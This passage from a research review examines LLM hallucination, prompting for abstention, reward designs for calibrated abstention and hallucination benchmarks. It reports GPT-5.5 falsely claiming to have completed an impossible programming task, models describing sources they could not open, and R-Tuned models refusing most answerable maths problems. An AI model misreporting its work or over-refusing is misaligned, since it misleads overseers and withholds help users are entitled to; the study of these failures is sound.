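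*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. Detection still worked, but how well it worked depended on the questions. In the ordinary model, the AUROC was 0.974 for biomedical questions, 0.811 for trivia and only 0.628 for questions that people typed into a search engine.

The evidence that these particular neurons matter was much weaker. Switching them off reduced accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers reduced it to 48.2%. Some of the loss might come from the model declining to answer more often, because the scoring counted refusals as wrong. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had activity closely correlated with that of neurons the method had not selected. Retraining the classifier on resampled data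 often selected different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the method finds a real signal but not a unique location for it. Switching off a handful of H-neurons is therefore unlikely to stop fabrication.

### Separating familiarity from knowledge

Training a model on invented people would make the dispute over grounding easier to settle, because researchers would know exactly what text it was trained on. Some people could appear in hundreds of passages that never gave their birthdays, and others in only a few passages that all did. After confirming that the model could recall the birthdays it had seen, researchers could reward it for abstaining on some of the missing ones, then test it on people left out of this abstention training. If it still invented birthdays for the familiar names, its signal would track familiarity.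 If it abstained for those names and answered for the rarer ones, the signal would track whether it had learned the birthday, which Ackermann and Emanuilov say is impossible.

A third group of people could have false birthdays that the training text repeated many times. The model would probably give these birthdays confidently, as would a person who had read the same text. This error shows that knowing what one has learned is different from knowing what is true, but it doesn't show that the model can't tell what it has learned.

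Researchers could also compare output probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, stated confidence and probes on the same questions, using current models and topics absent from the probes' training data. They would need to separate errors that a model makes only sometimes from those it repeats every time, because agreement can't detect the repeated errors and output probabilities may miss them too. If a probe could detect repeated errors on a new topic, the network would contain information about its mistakes that can't be found by reading its answers.

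## Whether telling a model to be careful changes its answers

People often add a request such as "do not make anything up" or "check your work" to a question. If a model has some information about its likely errors, such a request might lead it to use that information. But these are requests for different things, and they don't all have the same benefit.

### What an instruction can change

Some instructions change how confident a model must be before it answers. "Say 'I don't know' if you are unsure" raises that threshold, and "make your best guess" lowers it. Both affect only whether the model gives its best candidate answer, not what that answer is. Raising the threshold can therefore replace a wrong answer with an abstention but not with a right answer, and it usually makes the model withhold some right answers too.

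Other instructions make the model compute more, for example by asking it to work step by step or check a result. The extra computation can turn a wrong answer into a right one, as visible reasoning did for Qwen3.8-27B in Lee's tests with rearrangements. It helps only when the answer follows from the question and what the model has learned, so it can't produce a birthday that the training data never contained.

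An instruction can also bring in new information by telling the model to search the web or quote a document. Retrieval greatly improved accuracy on Ackermann and Emanuilov's questions about rivers. But this doesn't help if the model has no search tool or the source doesn't contain the answer.

Lowering GPT-5-mini's threshold for answering a question added little to the number it got right. Kalai and colleagues asked it the SimpleQA questions twice, once without instructions and once with a note that errors carried no penalty, so it should guess if unsure. The share of questions it left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, which is almost ten extra wrong answers for every extra right one. The older o4-mini answered nearly everything even without the note, and its accuracy hardly changed when the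 note was added.

### Stating the cost of an error

An open rubric gives the model the exact threshold to use. Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it is uncertain which version they tested.

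The prompt offered full credit for a right answer, none for a wrong one, and 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of full credit for abstaining. These offers create the same incentives as deducting 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error and giving nothing for an abstention. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. The expected score of a guess is then

with a one-point penalty: 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2
with a three-point penalty: 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

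Since abstaining scores zero, the model should guess in the first case and abstain in the second.

The table shows mean scores with a one-point penalty. The last column gives the model's accuracy when the prompt told it to guess. The model would get the same score if it gave only those right answers and abstained on everything else.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Perfect abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
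| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Stating the rule helped every model, but not by much. It closed a little over two-fifths of the gap to perfect abstention for Grok 4 and about a tenth for Gemini 3 Pro.

The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. At the three-point penalty, answering was worthwhile only when a model had more than a 75% chance of being right, but fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. A model that overestimates its accuracy will answer too often even if it follows the rule exactly, but a model might also answer too often because it fails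 to apply the rule. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. The experiment therefore shows how well models can respond to explicit stakes, not how they behave in ordinary use.

### Comparing two answers

The same experiment included a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it returned "I don't know".

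The next table shows the results when the question included no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the reported scores and may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
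| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every right answer it removed. For all four models, this improves the overall score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. But on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, each model's score would have dropped by 3 to 13 points, which is why Kalai and colleagues think accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting such methods.

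With a one-point penalty, the check alone gave scores of 0.52 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.28 for GPT-5, 0.21 for Grok 4 and 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5. It did clearly better than the stated rule for Gemini and GPT-5, and about equally well for the other two. Combining the rule and the check added another 0.02 to 0.05. Disagreement between two answers evidently reveals some errors that the models still make when given only a threshold. But the check requires two answers and a judgement for each question, and it misses any error that the model makes both times.

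### Plain requests to admit ignorance

Most people would ask a model to be careful in plainer words than a scoring rule. In an example from OpenAI's preprint, the prompt was "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." DeepSeek-V3 answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01 in three attempts. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so all three were wrong.

This prompt is a poor test of whether a model can follow an instruction to abstain, because it asks for a date in a fixed format without specifying what to write if the model doesn't know the date. The preprint's question about the Ds in DEEPSEEK has the same flaw. It asks for the number "with no commentary" if the model knows it, but doesn't specify what to write otherwise. That wording also discourages the model from spelling out the word, which is how DeepSeek-R1 got the answer right. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also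 miscounted, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

Clearer wording can have a large effect. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an explicit instruction to respond "I don't know" when uncertain, using PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. After each abstention, the model had to give its best guess, which showed how many right answers it had withheld.

They compared this instruction with their own prompt, I-CALM, which asks the model to state its confidence and announces a payoff of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If q is the probability of being right, answering pays only when

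q − (1 − q) > 0.4

which means when q is above 0.7. The prompt also lists five principles, including "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence". Another comparison used no payoffs or principles. Instead, the researchers ranked the model's answers by stated confidence and kept as many of the top ones as I-CALM did.

The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini per 100 questions, calculated from the rates that Zong and colleagues report.

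| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Answers with the highest stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |

The plain instruction removed nearly nine-tenths of the wrong answers but also half of the right ones. In more than a third of the cases where the model abstained, it answered correctly when it had to guess.

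The same instruction affected other models very differently. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's wrong answers fell from 44 per 100 questions to 23, and its right answers from 56 to 48. Llama-3-8B's response rate fell to 0.2%. The words "when uncertain" don't specify how uncertain a model must be before it declines to answer, so that threshold depends largely on the model's training.

I-CALM avoided the extreme reactions. Zong and colleagues measure how well abstentions target errors by adding the share of errors caught to the share of right answers kept and subtracting 1. Averaged over the three models, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher on this measure than the best alternative that answered the same number of questions, although stated confidence worked slightly better for GPT-5 mini. When they tested the parts of the prompt separately, the payoff for abstaining had the largest effect, and the principles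 helped concentrate abstentions on likely errors. General advice not to assume things without evidence may therefore help somewhat, but announcing a reward for abstaining seems to matter more.

### Abstaining because the prompt mentions it

A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is responding to its own uncertainty. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, when told to abstain, declined all 100 questions in a test that withheld the evidence needed to answer. GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62. Since abstaining was correct every time, a program that declined everything would also have scored 100%. In another part of the study, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrongly abstained on 10% of the answerable questions.

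In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that adding an option such as "Unknown" made models decline questions they could answer. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated random word had a similar effect. The correct answers were still present in the written reasoning and in the models' middle layers, so later layers seem to have overridden them. The effect appeared after models were trained to follow instructions. It was stronger on harder problems and weaker in larger models.

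This may partly explain why Llama-3-8B declined to answer almost every question, whether or not it could have answered correctly, but it can't fully explain GPT-5 mini's behaviour. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 mini abstained on 88% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. Something in the model therefore distinguished the two groups, even though the instruction made it abstain too often in both.

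### Warnings about false details

A model can also go wrong by accepting a false statement in the prompt. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote short clinical cases with made-up details. According to the company Respan, each of the 300 cases had one false detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or condition. The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it elaborated on the false detail.

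A warning in the prompt reduced the average hallucination rate across models from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature didn't help significantly. This is to be expected if a false detail in the prompt changes which continuation is most likely, because a lower temperature only makes the model produce that continuation more often.

The warning is worth including because it prevents more than half of GPT-4o's errors, but the model still accepts nearly a quarter of invented details, so it isn't safe to use unsupervised in medicine. These rates also don't measure how often the warning made models question genuine details, which would be equivalent to withholding a right answer.

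Newer models don't necessarily hallucinate less. Respan reports that in a 2026 follow-up, GPT-5 hallucinated in 65% of cases when the prompt included no warning, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

### Requests for short answers

Some instructions make errors more likely without mentioning accuracy. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, tested 17 models with questions based on satirical articles and other unreliable texts. When asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won an election, one model answered that Italy would send Carabinieri under a secret agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

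Le Jeune and colleagues compared neutral instructions with several that asked for brief answers. Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with accuracy falling by up to 20%. The researchers suggest that a short answer leaves out the explanation needed to reject a false claim. In the French example, a reply of a few words can name a country, but it takes at least a sentence to explain that the story is false. A short reply also allows less computation for a model that doesn't reason before answering.

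The questions in this comparison were based on misinformation, so the result doesn't show that short answers are less accurate in general. Someone who asks for the capital of France probably loses no accuracy by asking for a one-word answer. The risk arises when the question contains a false assumption that the user hasn't noticed.

The user's tone also affects the answer. Le Jeune and colleagues presented false claims either tentatively ("Could it be true that...") or confidently ("I firmly believe that..."). Ten of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting the confident claims, by up to 15%. The three Claude models showed no significant effect of tone, but all three did significantly worse when asked to be brief. Users can therefore reduce some errors by asking neutral questions and allowing answers long enough to include a correction.

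### Asking a model to check its answer

An instruction to check an answer gives the model more computation but no new information. It can also do harm, because the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, f the fraction of wrong answers that checking corrects, and b the fraction of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)f − ab

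If a model gets 50% of its answers right at first, checking them raises its accuracy as long as it corrects a larger fraction of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. A model that starts at 90% has nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the fraction it corrects has to be more than nine times the fraction it spoils. Asking for a check is therefore riskier when the model was probably right already.

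Telling a model to be careful will probably help when the model can compute the answer. GPT-4 recognised most of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues presented each one in a new conversation. A check in the same conversation may be less effective because the model can stay consistent with its earlier mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to check their running totals didn't fully stop earlier errors from causing new ones.

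The gain in accuracy seems small for obscure facts. In the part of their experiment without a penalty, Kalai and colleagues had each model generate two answers and choose the better one. Accuracy rose from 71% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 50% to 51% for GPT-5, from 49% to 51% for Grok 4, and from 46% to 47% for Claude Opus 4.5. These gains are statistically significant, so the models could sometimes recognise the better answer. But choosing can't help when both answers are wrong, which is likely if the model never learned the fact.

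Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, report that asking for step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in some cases, but that errors persisted in others whatever the prompt. They tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. To measure how much the prompt matters, they calculated how far each model's hallucination rate with each prompt was from that model's average rate, then averaged these distances. The median of the resulting figures was about 8 percentage points. The same measure for differences between models given the same prompt was about 6 points.

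These figures suggest the choice of prompt can matter about as much as the choice of model, though the figures depend on which prompts and models the researchers included. Anh-Hoang and colleagues also use the medians to decide whether a hallucination comes mainly from the prompt or from the model. About half the cases will then count as sensitive to the prompt even if all the effects are small, so this classification is weak evidence about what causes hallucinations.

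### Choosing an instruction

For a calculation, it is most useful to ask the model to write out its steps, or to write a program if it can run one. If the user needs a fact, the most useful request is to search or to quote a supplied source. These requests can increase the number of right answers, so the user can avoid some wrong answers without losing right ones.

When neither is possible, the best instruction depends on how much an error costs. The results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA make it possible to compare three prompts by subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer:

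| Penalty for an error | Question alone | I-CALM | "I don't know" if uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 36 | 23 |
| Half a point | 19 | 26 | 19 |
| One point | −6 | 16 | 16 |
| Three points | −110 | −24 | 3 |

The scores are per 100 questions and come from unrounded figures. Asking the question alone scores best when errors carry almost no penalty, and I-CALM scores best when the penalty is half a point. With a penalty of one point, I-CALM and the plain instruction score about the same. With a penalty of three points, only the plain instruction scores above zero, even though it makes the model withhold half of its right answers. Excessive caution can therefore be reasonable when errors are heavily penalized, but this comparison covers one model and one set of questions, and the same instruction would make Llama-3-8B useless.

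### A test with the same questions throughout

The studies above used different models, questions and definitions of an error, so their results are hard to compare. A better test would give the same questions to several current models and change only the instruction. The questions should cover calculations, well-known facts, obscure facts and false premises. Some should contain only accurate details, to measure how often models express needless doubt. Each instruction should be tested in several wordings, because sentences with the same meaning may have different effects.

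Researchers should make the model guess after every abstention, as Zong and colleagues did. If a request to be careful only changes the model's threshold for answering, its answers and forced guesses together should be as accurate as its answers without the request. If they are more accurate, the request has also changed how the model works out its answers. When researchers ask a model to check its answers, they should report separately how many wrong answers it corrected and how many right answers it made wrong, since the two could largely cancel out in the overall accuracy.

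They could also ask for a confidence estimate with each response to find out why the models did so badly with the three-point penalty. A model that answers despite stating 60% confidence is not applying the 75% rule, while one that states 90% but is right only 60% of the time is applying the rule to a bad estimate. They could check for the effect Ling and colleagues describe by offering a meaningless word in place of "I don't know" in some prompts. If models chose that word as often as they abstained, and on the same questions, their abstentions would be weak evidence that the instruction had made them draw on their stored knowledge.

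## How far training for abstention reduces fabrication

If models fabricate because training rewards guessing, changing the reward should make the same network fabricate less. Shi and colleagues found that mixing a few unanswerable examples into training restored much of the models' tendency to decline flawed mathematics problems. Questions about obscure facts are a harder test, because the model has to separate the facts it has learned from those it hasn't.

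### A reward with three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

The training software has the model write several replies to the same question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Replies above the average become more likely, and replies below it become less likely. Suppose the model writes four replies, of which one is right, two are wrong and one is an abstention:

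three-way reward: average = (1 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = −0.25
two-way reward: average = (1 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = −0.5

With the three-way reward, the abstention scores 0, which is above average, so training makes the model more likely to abstain on such questions. The two-way reward makes abstention less likely because it scores the abstention −1, which is below average. When right answers outnumber wrong ones, the three-way reward also discourages abstention, because the average is then above 0. The model should therefore learn to abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right, the same threshold as with a one-point error penalty. This training doesn't require anyone to label in advance which questions the model can answer.

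Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three collections not used in the training. Most questions in NaturalQuestions require a single fact, while those in HotpotQA and MuSiQue require the model to combine several. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers for Llama without documents to consult. The remaining replies were abstentions.

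| Questions | Before training: right / wrong | Two-way reward: right / wrong | Three-way reward: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40.1 / 44.5 | 42.8 / 57.2 | 38.7 / 16.3 |
| NaturalQuestions | 43.9 / 49.2 | 47.4 / 52.6 | 43.8 / 30.9 |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 / 53.9 | 40.2 / 59.8 | 33.2 / 18.9 |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 / 64.7 | 16.4 / 83.6 | 8.2 / 16.0 |

The two trained versions started from the same network and differed only in the reward for abstaining. One stopped abstaining altogether, and the other abstained on 45% of the CRAG questions. This is strong evidence that the reward can determine how often a transformer guesses.

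The results also bear on Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that rewards can't teach a model to abstain at the right times. The model trained with the two-way reward always answered, so its accuracy is roughly how often the network is right when it has to guess. On NaturalQuestions, the model trained with the three-way reward gave 8% fewer right answers than the two-way model and 41% fewer wrong ones. Random abstention would have reduced both by the same proportion, so the network must have used some information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, even on a collection of questions it hadn't trained on.

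The three-way reward worked less precisely on MuSiQue, where the model lost half of its right answers and about two-thirds of the answers it still gave were wrong. Correctly applying the 50% threshold would have meant declining most of the questions it still answered, so the model remained overconfident on the hardest type of question. All four collections consist of general-knowledge questions with short answers, so they don't show whether the training would carry over to a specialised field such as tax law.

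### The cost of too much caution

A model can also learn from example answers to abstain. In a method called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues had the model attempt each training question 256 times. If every attempt was wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on the edited data.

R-Tuning reduced wrong answers but made the models much too cautious. Averaged over the four collections, it cut Qwen's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but it also cut right answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. The three-way reward reduced wrong answers almost as much, to 12.9%, and kept right answers at 18.6%. The difference was far greater in school mathematics, which neither method had used in training. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems. The R-Tuned model solved only 2.4% and declined 91.3%, while the model trained with the three-way reward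 solved 84.6%.

R-Tuning had apparently taught the model to answer "I don't know" to questions in general. The attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to abstain, which Ackermann and Emanuilov present as evidence of a limit in the architecture, may have failed for a similar reason. Labels made in advance also become outdated as training changes what the model can answer. Wei and colleagues suggest this is why adding such labels to the three-way reward didn't improve it.

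Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. A guess that is right with probability q has an expected reward of 2q − 1, so if the reward for abstaining is r, guessing has a higher expected reward only when q is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents, and accuracy is calculated from the reported scores.

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Right | Wrong | No answer |
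|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed almost seven wrong answers for every right one. Raising it again, to 0.5, removed more right answers than wrong ones. Abstention therefore loses few right answers while the model is giving up its worst guesses, and more once it has to give up answers that are probably right.

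### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence instead of abstaining. The reward for each answer is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, which averages 0.36. If it states 90%, it earns 0.99 or −0.81, which averages only 0.27. Overstating its confidence therefore costs the model reward, and so does understating it.

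Damani and colleagues prove that the model does best by giving its most probable answer with an accurate confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% avoids the penalty but scores exactly zero. An answer with an accurate confidence p scores p² on average, so even one with a 10% chance of being right scores higher than a deliberate error. The proof doesn't work for every way of scoring confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, for instance, accurately stating 10% would score less than zero on average, so the deliberate error would score higher.

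The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the necessary facts. Ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers, produced 63.0% accuracy and an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, the same gap as if the model had always reported 100% confidence. The new reward reduced the gap to 3 points with almost the same accuracy, 62.1%.

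The improvement carried over only partly to other questions. On six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics, the average gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training and 40 before any reinforcement learning. The ranking of answers carried over better, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other sets. Ordinary training left the AUROC at 0.50, which is no better than chance. Accuracy on the new sets did not fall.

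Most of the benefit came from the reward, not from prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the ordinarily trained model, its gap on HotpotQA shrank only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the new reward had a gap of 9 points even without that reasoning.

When a model states its confidence, whoever deploys it can decide when it should abstain. A hospital could hide every answer below 95% while a quiz app showed them all, without retraining the model. But with an AUROC of 0.68, if you pair a wrong answer with a right one, the wrong answer has the higher confidence about a third of the time. A strict threshold on a new topic would therefore withhold many right answers and still let some wrong ones through.

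### How often deployed models guess

Both experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Outsiders can only compare the finished versions of the much larger models that people use every day. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, built for such comparisons. It has 6,000 short, difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

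If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unanswered questions, then

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It doesn't measure how often a user will see a wrong answer, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. The share of all questions answered wrongly is

i / (c + p + i + a) = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

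The test's main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

On the current version, v1.1, the hallucination rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives September results from the previous version. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5. The table converts these rates into shares of all questions. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its score and hallucination rate, and rounding may change any calculated figure by a point.

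| Model | Reading | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | No answer or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 86% | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 15% | 50% | 8% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October, v1.1 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October, v1.1 | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October, v1.1 | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |

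Readings from different versions aren't strictly comparable. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade the tests in its main index. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the October version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% between the September and October readings, while Astra's hardly changed. Removing easy questions does not obviously explain this fall, because the rate counts only questions that a model did not get right. A ten-point difference between models on different versions may therefore mean little, but the difference between 4% and 50% on the same version is too large to dismiss.

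Argon kept its error rate low partly by leaving about half of the questions without a full answer. For every 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 17 more right answers than Argon and 15 more wrong ones. If each right answer earns one point and each error loses one, Claude would score about 48 and Argon about 46. If each error loses three points, Claude would score about 13 and Argon about 42. Carbon had higher accuracy than Argon and made only slightly more errors, so a low error rate doesn't require withholding half the answers.

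A weak model can also look good by often declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues note that a program that never answered would have placed fourth among the 36 models in their original test. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower hallucination rates in that test, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

The spread shows that large language models don't inevitably guess at a high rate, but it doesn't establish that training for abstention produced the difference. The article *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed that model's architecture, size, training data or training methods. If competing companies also keep such details private, outsiders can't rule out a difference in the networks themselves. The models also know different amounts, and the prompt's instruction to abstain may affect some more than others.

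The same article reports that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of Apollo Research's trials, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven months after its researchers published their account of how rewards encourage models to guess. Understanding the cause evidently wasn't enough to prevent guessing, perhaps because training still put more weight on accuracy and success at tasks.

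Incentives outside the company may be changing. According to Raschka, the latest version of Artificial Analysis's main index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate on that test. For a model with Argon's results, guessing instead of abstaining on one more question would raise the index only if the guess had at least about a 50% chance of being right. That threshold is close to the one created by the one-point penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues discuss, but it applies to only one of the index's nine tests.

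### Long answers with sources

A model that doesn't know a birthday can decline the whole question. In a long answer about a legal case or a medical guideline, it may know most of the material but lack some details, so it has to leave out or qualify individual claims. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for their factual claims.

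To limit costs, the researchers ran each model on 100 of the opening questions in law, research and medicine and on all 200 in programming. They sampled up to five claims from each answer in the first three fields. An automatic judge looked for each cited source, opened its full text where possible, and checked whether it supported the claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source was wrong or did not support it. In programming, a whole reply counted as a hallucination if it contained an invented package, function or argument.

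Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, 30.2%. Without web search, its rate was 60.0%, and the lowest rate for any model was 53.8%, for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. These rates count a true claim as a hallucination if its citation is wrong, so they don't measure how often the models make false statements. They also can't be compared with the AA-Omniscience rates, which are based on whole questions.

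Web search helped the models cite real sources much more than it helped them report those sources accurately. The table shows how often each kind of failure occurred on the research questions.

| Model | Wrong or nonexistent source | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
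| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

In one example, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and wrote that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". In fact, the questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would miss the error.

Some of these failures come from the search tools. Many research papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they described papers they had not read in full. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited encyclopaedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, which probably explains much of the difference between the two models. Neither problem has much to do with the architecture. But the models could have said when they couldn't open a paper, and they often described its contents instead.

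The benefit of searching varied by field. Searching reduced Claude's rate from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines, but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal questions, and its rate in programming rose slightly. GPT-5.2's rate halved in programming and rose slightly in law. Retrieval therefore complements training for abstention but doesn't replace it, since the model still has to detect when its sources don't contain what it is about to write.

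The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from research questions, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Errors of this size could affect the ranking of models with similar scores but could not produce the drop from 84% to 30%.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to see when models abstain. Some were about invented artworks and research papers, and others about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. A few mentions of an obscure paper in the training data may make its title familiar without supplying its contents, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but not his papers. Training that rewards abstention only on invented items could therefore miss the questions on which models are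 most likely to fabricate.

The same test complicates the evidence that reasoning training reduces abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI and DeepSeek may have rewarded different behaviour when they trained their models to reason, but neither the test nor the models' public results show whether they did.

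### A controlled test on a large model

The most useful experiment would repeat Wei and colleagues' comparison on a current frontier model. A developer could post-train several copies of one pretrained network on the same data, changing only the reward for abstaining. This would remove the differences in architecture and knowledge that make the gap between Gemini and GPT-6 Astra impossible to interpret.

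To test whether a model abstains selectively, researchers should make it guess after every abstention, as in Zong and colleagues' study. If the model is much less accurate on the questions it declined than on those it answered, say 10% against 70%, it is abstaining selectively. If the two figures are close, it has learned to decline more often without learning when to do so. The test should cover topics left out of the abstention training and include obscure real items as well as invented ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov's account predicts similar accuracy for declined and answered questions on these new topics, whereas the incentive view predicts a clear difference.

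Training with several values of the abstention reward would show how many right answers the model loses for each reduction in errors. If errors on new topics stayed high until the model abstained on most of the questions it could have answered correctly, the problem would lie in the network's signal about what it knows, and changing the reward further would not help much.

The test should also include long answers, with a reward for each claim rather than for the whole reply. A model could get a high reward by writing only a few safe sentences, so the researchers would have to count the correct and useful claims it leaves out as well as the unsupported ones it removes. They should run the test both with the full text of the relevant sources and with search results alone. If unsupported claims persisted when the model had the full text, missing information could not explain them.

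## Whether other architectures track steps better or fabricate less

If the transformer architecture causes a failure, replacing it while keeping the training similar should reduce that failure. Researchers have tried this for state tracking, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. These models provide only indirect evidence about fabrication.

### How a recurrent model carries a state forward

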